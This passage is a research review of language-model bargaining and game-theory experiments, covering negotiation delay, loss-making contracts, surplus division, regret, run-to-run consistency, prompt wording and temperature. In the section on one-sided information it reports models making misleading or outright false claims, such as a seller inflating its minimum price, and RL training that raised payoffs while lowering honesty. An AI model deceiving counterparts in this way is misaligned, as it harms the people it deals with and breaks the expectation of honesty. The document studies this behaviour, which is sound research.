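The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It tested each company's flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max), a mid-tier model and an older baseline. In the core experiment, each model played both sides in 16 settings with 15 runs per setting, for 2,160 runs in all. The prompt gave the payoff formulas, the prior and both discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy.

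| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of best possible surplus | Same, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

In equilibrium, bargaining takes slightly more than one round on average, because a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer. The models took more than twice as long. Delay alone lost them between 21 and 34 percent of the best possible surplus, depending on the discount factors. The flagship models wrote better contracts than the baseline models but took longer to agree on them, so the two groups did equally well after discounting. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model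 at 3.75 rounds, realized 98.7 percent of the surplus before discounting and 50.8 percent after.

These averages don't prove that any particular refusal was a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player gains by refusing if its eventual payoff, before discounting, rises by more than about 11 percent per round of waiting, which may well happen against an opponent that keeps conceding. Each refusal can make sense against such an opponent, even though both players would earn more by settling at once.

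Some of the delay looks avoidable. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, its negotiations shortened from 2.95 to 2.53 rounds and its discounted surplus rose from 70.7 to 78.5 percent. The prompt may also have contributed to the delay. It included a statement to both players that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, but in theory an impatient buyer keeps only 16 percent even when it proposes. A model that took the statement literally had a reason to refuse the first offer and make its own.

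The models bargained for only slightly fewer rounds when delay reduced their payoffs. They took 3.39 rounds on average with both discount factors at 0.9, and 4.02 when discounting was removed from both the prompt and the payoffs.

Buyers who moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their opening offers usually revealed their private information to the seller. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint of the two demands. A contract for 60 units wastes about $366 of surplus whether demand is high or low. But negotiations that sellers opened took no longer than those that buyers opened, so the sellers' offers don't explain the delay.

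Liang and Xu also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the buyers' turns from their messages and written reasoning. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in about 14 percent of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in about 1 percent. The theory predicts this difference, but the high-demand buyers posed at the wrong times. They did so least often (9 percent of turns) when they were impatient and had the most to gain, and most often (18 percent) when both players were patient. In the calculation above, an impostor loses nearly $400 in that case.

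### Contracts that lose money

A player who refuses every offer finishes with zero, so accepting a contract with a negative expected payoff is a mistake whatever the other player knows, believes or plans to do next. It is the clearest failure to best-respond in this game, because some belief about the opponent can justify almost any other choice. The player doesn't need to infer anything to avoid it, since the buyer knows its own demand and the seller knows its own cost.

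When each model played itself, 19.2 percent of the baseline models' agreements were loss-making, compared with 0.6 percent for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. In games between flagships from different companies, Qwen3-Max was the seller in three loss-making deals.

The rate depends more on the type of model than on its tier. The two chat models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, had rates of 36.2 and 20.0 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only reasoning model in the baseline group.

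Buyers overpaid in 109 of the 138 bad deals, and sellers sold below cost in the other 29. A seller can check whether a price covers its costs with one multiplication, while a buyer has to work out how many units it can expect to sell. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit. Its expected revenue was $2,161, and it would have broken even only if it sold every unit. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and said this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

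The prompt explicitly ruled out loss-making deals, so these errors could come from bad arithmetic or from a failure to follow instructions. For the same reason, avoiding every such contract is an easy standard to meet. A model only has to compare two of its own numbers and can ignore the other player's incentives.

### Who gets the surplus

When each model played itself, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. When the models could exchange only numbers, Alibaba's average was still the highest, at 67 percent, so its lead doesn't depend on persuasive language. OpenAI's average rose to 52 percent, above Google's 46 percent, mostly because GPT-4o-mini's buyer share rose from 40 to 64 percent.

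A buyer in these games can get a large share of the surplus because the buyer is strong or because the seller is weak. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 percent of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers. Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 27 percent against the other two flagship models, so weak selling must explain a large part of the 91 percent.

The same ambiguity affects Liang and Xu's conclusion that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily earn more for its owner. They base this on a test in which they doubled the retail price to $120 and GPT-4o-mini earned more as a buyer than GPT-5.2, even after its bad deals and failed negotiations. But GPT-4o-mini was also buying from a GPT-4o-mini seller. When they paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 did better in both roles. As the seller, it left the buyer 35 percent of the surplus, and as the buyer, it took 52 percent. *Scaling Laws for Strategic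 Interactions* (2026), which tested more than 30 models in other negotiation games, also found that stronger models extract more from weaker ones.

The discount factors in the prompt moved the split too, but much less than they should have:

| δ_B | δ_S | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
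| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but the share barely changed. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in buyer shares. However, the four factors in their analysis explain only 15 percent of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 13.5 percent of the total. The model's provider is not one of the four factors.

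A firm can also put a discount factor in the prompt that differs from its true one. For five of the nine models, buyers with a true factor of 0.9 earned more on average when the prompt gave a lower one, although in theory a buyer described as less patient should get worse terms. The largest gain was $278 per contract, for GPT-4o-mini. The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of three values after seeing the results, which favors values that did well by chance.

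### When one side knows both limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied what each player knows. Despite the title, their models haggled over groceries and household goods such as rice, salt and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and the buyer's limit is always above the seller's. In each of up to six rounds, both players name a price and write a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Five models played themselves 80 times in each of four conditions. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero:

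| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that, for all five models, the player who knows both limits is at a disadvantage. That player should have the advantage, for example by holding out for a price that the other side can only just accept. They suggest that the uninformed player starts from an extreme price and the informed player concedes towards it. They also say that the prices are explained by informed players' deception and uninformed players' credulity, but these would favor the informed side.

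A simpler explanation may be that the table is mislabeled. For each one-sided condition, the player who has full knowledge under the paper's definition is the opposite of the one named in its results. If the experiments followed the definition, the headings of the table's two middle columns should be swapped, and the informed player did better after all.

The game-theoretic standard in this study is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the midpoint between the two players' limits. When both players knew both limits, all five models' prices differed from that midpoint by at most 7 percent of the surplus on average. But the midpoint is a standard for dividing the surplus and doesn't identify a best response. If both players name $1.80 in the last round, neither can gain by naming another price, and the same holds for every other price between their limits. So a deal far from the midpoint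 may involve no mistake by either player.

GPT-5.2 also rated the informed players' honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against their own interest. A player that withholds information without lying scores 2. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading but technically true statements. On a similar scale for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically, the uninformed players averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither player knew the other's limit, most credulity scores fell below 2. Some players lied outright in that condition. For example, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

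The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with its share of the surplus as the reward. Training the buyer against an unchanged seller raised the buyer's payoff by 34 or 37 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus and lowered its honesty by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal, the same mistake GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B made.

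When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved in the seller's favor, more negotiations failed, and up to 14 percent of the surplus was lost. At least in the printed example, the model learned to demand more without learning to argue better. Its messages are as bland as before training, but its price offers go past the other player's limit.

### Trading with strangers' values

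Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared language models with 216 people in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player's values for the other colors are private and drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Each player proposes three swaps during the game, and the other two accept or refuse.

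The game is too complex to solve for an exact equilibrium, so the benchmark is the largest total gain that a planner who knew everyone's values could arrange without making anyone worse off. Players who have to discover those values by bargaining can't be expected to reach it.

Qian and colleagues also programmed a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible set of values for the other players and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. It assumes that the others accept any swap that immediately benefits them, and it rules out values that don't fit the acceptances and refusals it observes. Although the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it doesn't play a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because it ignores what its own decisions reveal to the others.

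Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of the benchmark, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, GPT-4o groups achieved 62 percent and human groups 59 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other 2024 language model in the comparison, did worse. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave the other players a good deal and were usually accepted, while people proposed swaps that looked fairer but were refused more often.

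The Bayesian agents made selfish proposals, and the others often refused them, but a high refusal rate can be part of good play. For example, suppose a player values blue chips at $0.90 and knows nothing about the other two players' values. If it offers two green chips for two blue ones, at least one of the other players will want the swap with probability 0.69, so the expected gain is 0.69 × $0.80 = $0.55. If it offers three green chips instead, the probability rises to 0.92, but the expected gain falls by half, to 0.92 × $0.30 = $0.28.

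Every group in the study contained only one type of player, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4o's caution would have been a good response to people, or how much the Bayesian agents would have earned from opponents who refuse unfair offers.

### Regret in a table of results

To test whether a strategy suits a particular opponent, researchers have to vary the strategy and keep the opponent fixed. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this for negotiations over a set of items that the players value differently. They treated the choice of a negotiator as a single move in a larger game, with nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some fixed rules as the available moves. They estimated the larger game's payoffs, looked for its equilibria, and measured regret relative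 to those equilibria.

Liang and Xu's three flagships make a small example. Each cell gives the buyer's average profit and then the seller's, before discounting:

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $607, $926 | $845, $711 | $918, $616 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | $691, $843 | $836, $721 | $957, $587 |
| Qwen3-Max | $972, $467 | $1,158, $315 | $1,405, $131 |

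A firm that uses GPT-5.2 to buy from a GPT-5.2 seller earns $607. It would have earned $918 with Qwen3-Max, so its regret is $311. Qwen3-Max is the most profitable buyer against every seller, so its regret as a buyer is zero. Liang and Xu nevertheless describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in games between different companies' models, because it had the highest average buyer share, 67 percent. That average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, by far the most generous seller, while Qwen3-Max's average excludes the games it played against itself. But Qwen3-Max took longer to reach agreement, up to 4.7 rounds on average, so discounting could erase its lead.

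The table has one equilibrium in which each firm picks a single model, with GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max. Neither firm could gain by switching to another model in the table. However, GPT-5.2 earns only $29 more than Gemini-3-Pro would as the seller, and with 240 runs per cell that could easily be chance. Smithline and colleagues address this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded results and checking how much the estimates change.

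The zero regret for Qwen3-Max means only that two other models did no better. If S is the set of tested strategies and u(s, t) is the average payoff of strategy s against opponent t, the regret of s within the set is

max over s′ in S of u(s′, t) − u(s, t)

Full regret takes the maximum over every possible strategy, including other prompts, other models and simple rules such as demanding 90 percent and never moving. Adding strategies to S can raise this maximum but never lower it, so regret within a tested set is a lower bound on full regret. This example also has an upper bound, because a buyer can't earn more on average than the average surplus of $1,561 from a seller who never accepts a loss. The full regret of Qwen3-Max against GPT-5.2 is therefore between zero and $643, before discounting and apart from sampling error.

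An unusual opponent or challenger can make such results much more informative. In Smithline and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit, and a rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Training can also produce new challengers. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, a trained buyer out-earned the original Qwen3-8B buyer against the same seller by at least 34 percent of the surplus, so the original's regret was at least that large. If the comparison had included only untrained models, the estimated regret might have been near zero.

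## How much identical runs differ

The average payoffs in these comparisons all come from repeated runs, often just a few. Lin and colleagues ran each setting only 12 times, partly because they considered language models mostly consistent. In their results, o3 was perfectly consistent in some settings but very inconsistent in others.

### The same demand, different answers

The one-shot bargaining settings come in three versions, which differ in what the prompt tells the players about the future. Each row of the table covers 16 settings with 12 runs each:

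| The players | Runs that ended in agreement | Lowest and highest rate in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| will never meet again | 192 of 192 (100%) | 100% |
| may meet again in alternating roles | 183 of 192 (95%) | 83–100% |
| may meet again in the same roles | 146 of 192 (76%) | 58–92% |

In one of the same-role settings, a seller proposes how to split a prize worth 1. The players agreed in 58 percent of runs, and Lin and colleagues report the proposer's payoff as 0.58 ± 0.51. The proposer apparently made the same demand every time, and only the responder's answer changed. Seven agreements worth 1 to the proposer and five refusals worth 0 would produce these figures. The mean is 7/12, or 0.58. The squared distances from the mean add up to 7 × (5/12)² + 5 × (7/12)² = 2.92, and dividing by 11 and taking the square root gives 0.51.

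The other same-role settings with a prize of 1 fit this pattern. In all eight, the proposer's average payoff equals the agreement rate to two decimals, so every accepted demand was for practically the whole prize.

Chance easily explains the range of agreement rates, from 58 to 92 percent, so the range is not evidence that some stories or rules led to more refusals than others. If every setting had the same refusal rate of 24 percent, the number of agreements in 12 runs would vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The actual standard deviation is 1.3. The agreement rate was also the same whether a coin flip or the experimenter chose the proposer, at 73 of 96 runs each.

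These refusals may not be mistakes. In the version with 100 coins, an average payoff of 1.00 means that the proposer kept all 100 rather than the textbook 99, unless it could split a coin. If it kept all 100, the responder would get nothing either way, so refusing is as much a best response as accepting.

Responders accepted the same demand all 192 times when there were no later rounds, so indifference alone can't explain the pattern. A desire for a reputation that brings better offers later can explain it. Responders have less need of a reputation when the roles alternate, because they can expect to make their own demand next time, and o3 refused only 9 times in those settings.

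The proposers' choices are harder to justify. Like a professor facing an unreliable employer, they might have earned more by demanding less. Any concession smaller than 0.24 of the prize would have increased their earnings if it secured acceptance. The results can't show whether such concessions would have done so, because o3 hardly ever offered them.

### Refusals, coin flips and changes of scheme

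The persuasion settings have more sources of variation. In the three where the sender always proposes and the players never meet again, five of the 36 runs ended in refusal. Counting each refusal as 0 and each agreement as 2/3 reproduces the printed standard deviations of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.26, so the sender's scheme probably varied little between runs.

Receivers can't have refused in order to build a reputation, since there is no later game. The bargaining settings with identical payoffs and no later game produced no refusals in 96 runs. If refusals were equally likely in both games, all five would occur in the persuasion runs by chance only about once in 800 times. The signalling scheme therefore seems to have caused the refusals, whether the receiver miscalculated the posterior or the sender set *h* slightly above 1/2.

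In six other persuasion settings, a coin flip picks the proposer, who can get at most 1/3 as the receiver but 2/3 as the sender. Even if both players always used the same strategy, the proposer's payoff would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The printed figures are very close to that:

| Setting | Proposer's payoff | A set of 12 runs that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, roles may alternate later | 0.39 ± 0.19 | one refusal, eight payoffs of 1/3, three of 2/3 |
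| Grading students, roles may alternate later | 0.44 ± 0.16 | eight payoffs of 1/3, four of 2/3 |
| Selling products, same roles later | 0.53 ± 0.17 | five payoffs of 1/3, seven of 2/3 |

In the last two rows, the players agreed in every run, and the coin may account for all of the spread. These breakdowns are inferences from rounded averages. Lin and colleagues have published logs of the individual runs, which would show whether the breakdowns are correct.

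The scheme itself also seems to change between runs. When the sender always proposed over several rounds of the grading game, the players agreed in all 12 runs, yet the sender's payoff was 0.64 ± 0.06. Because there were no refusals and no coin flip to cause this variation, *h* must have differed between runs. For example, an *h* of 0.499 in ten runs and about 0.28 in the other two would produce these figures.

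Runs can also reach the same result by different routes. When o3 played the abstract bargaining game with several rounds and a fixed proposer, the proposer's payoff was 0.67 ± 0.00, but agreement took 1.33 ± 0.65 rounds. With 12 runs, those round figures are possible only if nine runs reached agreement in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether repeated attempts succeed) from trajectory consistency (whether they take the same steps). Here o3 showed outcome consistency but not trajectory consistency. The difference matters in this game because each extra round carried a 10 percent risk that bargaining would end without agreement.

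### What 12 runs can show

Suppose a model refuses an offer with probability p and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no refusals in 12 runs is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.22, so a model that accepts in all 12 runs could still have a true refusal rate as high as 22 percent, by the usual one-sided 95 percent standard. For n runs without a refusal, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

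| Runs | Highest refusal rate compatible with no refusals | Margin of error when the rate is near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | ±28 points |
| 40 | 7% | ±15 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±10 points |
| 192 | 1.5% | ±7 points |
| 480 | 0.6% | ±4.5 points |

If the refusal rate is similar in all 16 settings, the 192 agreements between players who never meet again are much better evidence than the results from any one setting. The seven agreements in 12 runs, by contrast, are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from 28 to 85 percent.

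A model can also look perfectly consistent because the software running the game chose its moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this when they rechecked their own results for *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had limited every reply to 1,024 tokens. Two reasoning models often used up this limit before they answered, and the software silently replaced the empty reply with a fixed move. In a bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of 1,280 decisions for Kimi K2 and 1,101 of 1,280 for GPT-5-mini.

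When a model failed to answer in an auction, the program entered the equilibrium bid for it. This happened in almost 89 percent of Kimi K2's turns, so the model appeared to bid optimally. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose between cooperating and betraying each other, 78 percent of Kimi K2's replies were empty, and the program recorded each one as a betrayal. The first release of the study had described Kimi K2 as timing its betrayals strategically.

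### Identical prompts and reworded prompts

A model that answers one prompt consistently may not give the same answer to another prompt with the same payoffs. The clearest evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which had models play matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options and one player wins if the picks match. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, varying only the letters that named the options and the order in which they appeared, and collected 40 replies per version from the models with downloadable weights.

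When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering and the payoffs favored neither option, it picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Each option came first in half of the prompts, so the model's average was exactly 50 percent. This would look like random choice to someone who saw only the average, and like a firm preference to someone who used only one prompt. For 65 of the 72 prompt versions in which one player's prize was larger, Gemma 4 made the same choice in all 40 replies.

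The letters used to name the options also affected the models' choices when they had to answer immediately. Qwen3.8 chose an option named J 29 percentage points less often than the same option named F, and Nemotron 3.5 chose an option named Z 48 points more often than the same option named W.

Rewriting the description can have an even larger effect. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least that high, and the opponent can challenge the claim. They described the game as a story, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs, and counted how often a player with a 3 or less exaggerated:

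| Model | Story | Formal description | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

Each figure comes from about 100 decisions in ten games. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with these low numbers bluff two thirds of the time. A researcher who used the formal description would have reported that GPT-4o-mini bluffs at the equilibrium rate, and one who used the story would have reported that it hardly bluffs. The narrative may not have caused the difference, because only the story used the word "bluff" and only the other two prompts displayed the currently allowed claims in every round. But Claude Haiku's bluffing rate barely changed across the same three prompts.

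Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested rewording more systematically, with 40 descriptions of each of seven one-shot games. They fitted a regression to data from some of the descriptions to predict a model's choice from the payoffs alone. They then fitted the same regression to data from a new description and compared the two sets of predictions for that description. Their measure, the total variation distance, is 0 if the predictions relate to the model's choices in the same way and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It averaged 0.35 for four older models.

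The distance was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for games presented as a table of payoffs. It was 0.46 for contributions to a public good, 0.48 for the ultimatum game, and about 0.53 for games about giving money away or trusting someone with it. Dong and colleagues suggest that wording influences choices in games where ideas about fairness or cooperation can apply. Telling the models to reason first reduced the distance by 80 percent in the payoff-table games but raised it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most stable models in the three games they tested it on, none of which involved bargaining.

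The average total variation distance of 0.35 can make the differences seem larger than they are, because it measures how often the predictions differ but not by how much. Dong and colleagues added the description as a variable to a regression that already contained the payoffs. It explained a further 8 percent of the variation in choices without reasoning and 3 percent with reasoning. Those figures may be somewhat too low, because a description could also change how strongly a model responds to the payoffs.

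Two smaller tests found little effect, but neither is strong evidence of stability. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), GPT-4o's ultimatum-game results barely changed when another model rewrote the prompts. However, the test covered only games in which the proposer had been given a greedy character, so the wording had less room to affect the results.

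*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) turned a public-goods game into a story about a community project. Llama 3.1 70B's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens out of 20, but o1-mini's rate of free riding (contributing nothing while benefiting from the others) fell from 69 to 46 percent. The story version ran only once, so both results could be due to chance.

The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that giving four models a list of options, instead of letting them name any number, significantly changed their choices in about half of the tests with behavioral games. In a separate task with 25 budget decisions, putting all 25 into one prompt made each of two small models less consistent across its own decisions, but had no such effect on GPT-4o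 or DeepSeek-V3.

### Temperature and rounding

Studies use different temperatures. Of 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used 0, five used 1 and one used 0.7. Two tried several values and found no significant differences.

The results of newer experiments mostly match those two. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) ran seven auction formats with GPT-4o at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The formats that led to the largest bidding errors were nearly the same at all three. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), asking models what they expected others to contribute made them contribute more. The size of this effect varied, but it was positive for every model family at all four temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.

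*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had groups of models harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. When all players had equal power, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preserved the resource in every run at every temperature, and total payoffs varied by less than about 5 percent. But there were only five runs per temperature, and five runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 45 percent.

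All of these tests compare averages. A higher temperature can leave the average unchanged but make individual runs less predictable, which matters to someone who uses a model for a single negotiation.

Temperature also affects estimates of how rationally a model plays. The quantal response formula for random mistakes has the same form as the rule that turns token scores into probabilities. If a model makes more mistakes at a higher temperature, fitting the formula will give a lower estimate of its rationality, even though the model hasn't changed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran their games at temperature 1, so they treat their fitted values as descriptions of the data rather than measures of rationality.

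Even at temperature 0, rounding can change a reply. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a machine rounded every sum to a whole number, (0.4 + 0.4) + 1 would give 2, but 0.4 + (0.4 + 1) would give 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order can change because a provider's servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can determine how the software groups the additions. The reply to one user can then depend on how many others sent requests at the same moment. Different hardware can have a similar effect, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often have no control over the hardware.

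Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of the additions fixed. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that does so, and 1,000 runs of the small model Qwen3-8B with that software produced identical outputs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 61.5 percent.

Exact repetition lets other researchers check a result, but 12 identical outputs from a deterministic system provide no more evidence about how the model plays than one output does. The 22 percent bound does not apply in this case, because it assumes 12 independent draws.

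### When the model itself changes

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which users accessed under the same names. On one task, distinguishing prime from composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent.

Lin and colleagues give dated versions for o3 and GPT-4.1 mini but only general names for their other three models, such as "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has used for more than one version of V3. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends reporting at least the approximate version and the date of the experiment, and notes that only models with downloadable weights can be kept fixed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their data, so nobody can repeat their test of the three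 descriptions on the model that reacted most strongly.

Announced upgrades change results as well. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave models a task from economic experiments on effort, and performance rose 22 percent between Gemini Pro 2.5 and 3.1 and 21 percent between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that models become more deterministic as they get more capable. If so, o3's refusal rates may overstate how much current models vary between identical runs. Those models could still vary between prompts, as Gemma 4 did.

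### Measuring reliability

When researchers compare several models, they can calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the models. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the variance between models divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance between runs of the same model. The reliability of an average of n runs is then

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Business Arena* (2026) applied this to models that run competing businesses in a simulated market. It reported a reliability of 0.893 for an average of five runs and 0.944 for ten, which implies a ρ of about 0.63 for a single run. More than a third of the variation in single-run results was therefore noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average net worth, but it finished one of its ten runs with less money than it started with.

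The intraclass correlation can mislead in games, where many outcomes are all-or-nothing. It is undefined for o3's 192 agreements if each payoff is counted as a share of the prize, because the shares don't vary. Adding a very weak model to the comparison also raises it, even if none of the models has become more consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which calculates it over tasks instead of models, recommends reporting it with accuracy and the variance between repeated attempts.

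A two-part analysis suits bargaining better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first measures how often runs succeed, then how much scores vary among the successful runs. For the seller's demand, this method gives an agreement rate of 58 percent and almost no variation in payoff among the agreements. The agreement outcome has a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome. The payoff result needs some care because it excludes the offers that the responder refused, which may have been the greediest.

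An overall average can also hide where results are unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks for AI agents and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 percent for one model to 46 percent for another. On a larger set of tasks, the second model's standard deviation was 0.35 on the tasks that varied but only 0.007 on the median task. Gains and losses nearly canceled out in the average. o3's refusals in bargaining were similarly concentrated.

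### What a study should report

For each run, a study should publish the offer or scheme, the response and both payoffs, along with any coin flips or random endings. Readers can then tell whether a responder who refused gave up any gain, which they can't learn from an average payoff. The study should also give the exact model version, the dates, the temperature and the limit on reply length.

Researchers should count invalid replies separately and never have a program replace them with a move. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 studies, and only four reported how many replies were invalid.

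The number of runs should depend on the claim. To show that a model makes a certain mistake less than 5 percent of the time, a researcher needs 59 runs without that mistake. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 such runs.

Those runs should not all use the same prompt. Suppose a researcher tests W wordings with R runs each. If σ_b² is the variance between wordings and σ_w² the variance between identical runs, the variance of the overall average is

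σ_b²/W + σ_w²/(WR)

More runs per wording reduce only the variance from differences between identical runs, while more wordings also reduce the variance from differences between wordings. A model like Gemma 4 nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt but is sensitive to the order of the options, so 12 runs of one prompt are hardly better than one. Six wordings with two runs each would also take 12 runs, but they would reduce the variance from wording to a sixth and still allow a rough estimate of how much identical runs differ.

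## Randomizing on purpose and switching between rounds

A model that answers the same prompt differently across runs may be playing well. In matching pennies, a player who always picks heads loses every round to an opponent who notices. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. A plan that gives each action a set probability is called a mixed strategy.

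In equilibrium, randomizing stops the opponent from profiting by predicting the next pick, but it doesn't raise the player's own payoff. Against an opponent who picks heads half of the time, heads and tails earn the same, so either pick is a best response.

A player can choose each option at the right frequency and still be completely predictable, for example by alternating between heads and tails so that each comes up half of the time.

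The same is true of the professor in the grading game, who at h = 1/2 should toss a coin for each weak student. Suppose the professor instead praises every second weak student, and the employer knows this and sees the grades in order. After an unpraised student, the next weak student is certain to be praised. The student directly after an unpraised one therefore gets praise whether excellent or weak, so the employer's belief that this student is excellent stays at 1/3 and it refuses to hire. It still hires the other praised students. A third of all students come directly after an unpraised one, so the share hired falls from 2/3 to 1/3, no better than with honest grading.

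### Stating a probability and producing it

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the senders chose two probabilities, and software made the random draws. The choice of h = 0.499 shows that o3 could find the right probability, but not that it would praise 49.9 percent of weak students if it graded them one at a time.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the second skill. They gave GPT-4o some options with a probability for each, asked it to pick one, and repeated each request 200 times at temperature 1:

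| Requested probabilities | GPT-4o's picks |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| A 30%, B 70% | B every time |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | the first in 98% of calls |
| 1 or 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | the first every time |

GPT-4o clearly responded to the probabilities, because its pick moved from A to B when the researchers swapped them, but it seems to have used them to identify the best answer. Raising the temperature to the provider's maximum of 2 couldn't have produced the 70/30 split. In that task, A's score was 14.75 above B's, and turning that gap into odds of 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17.

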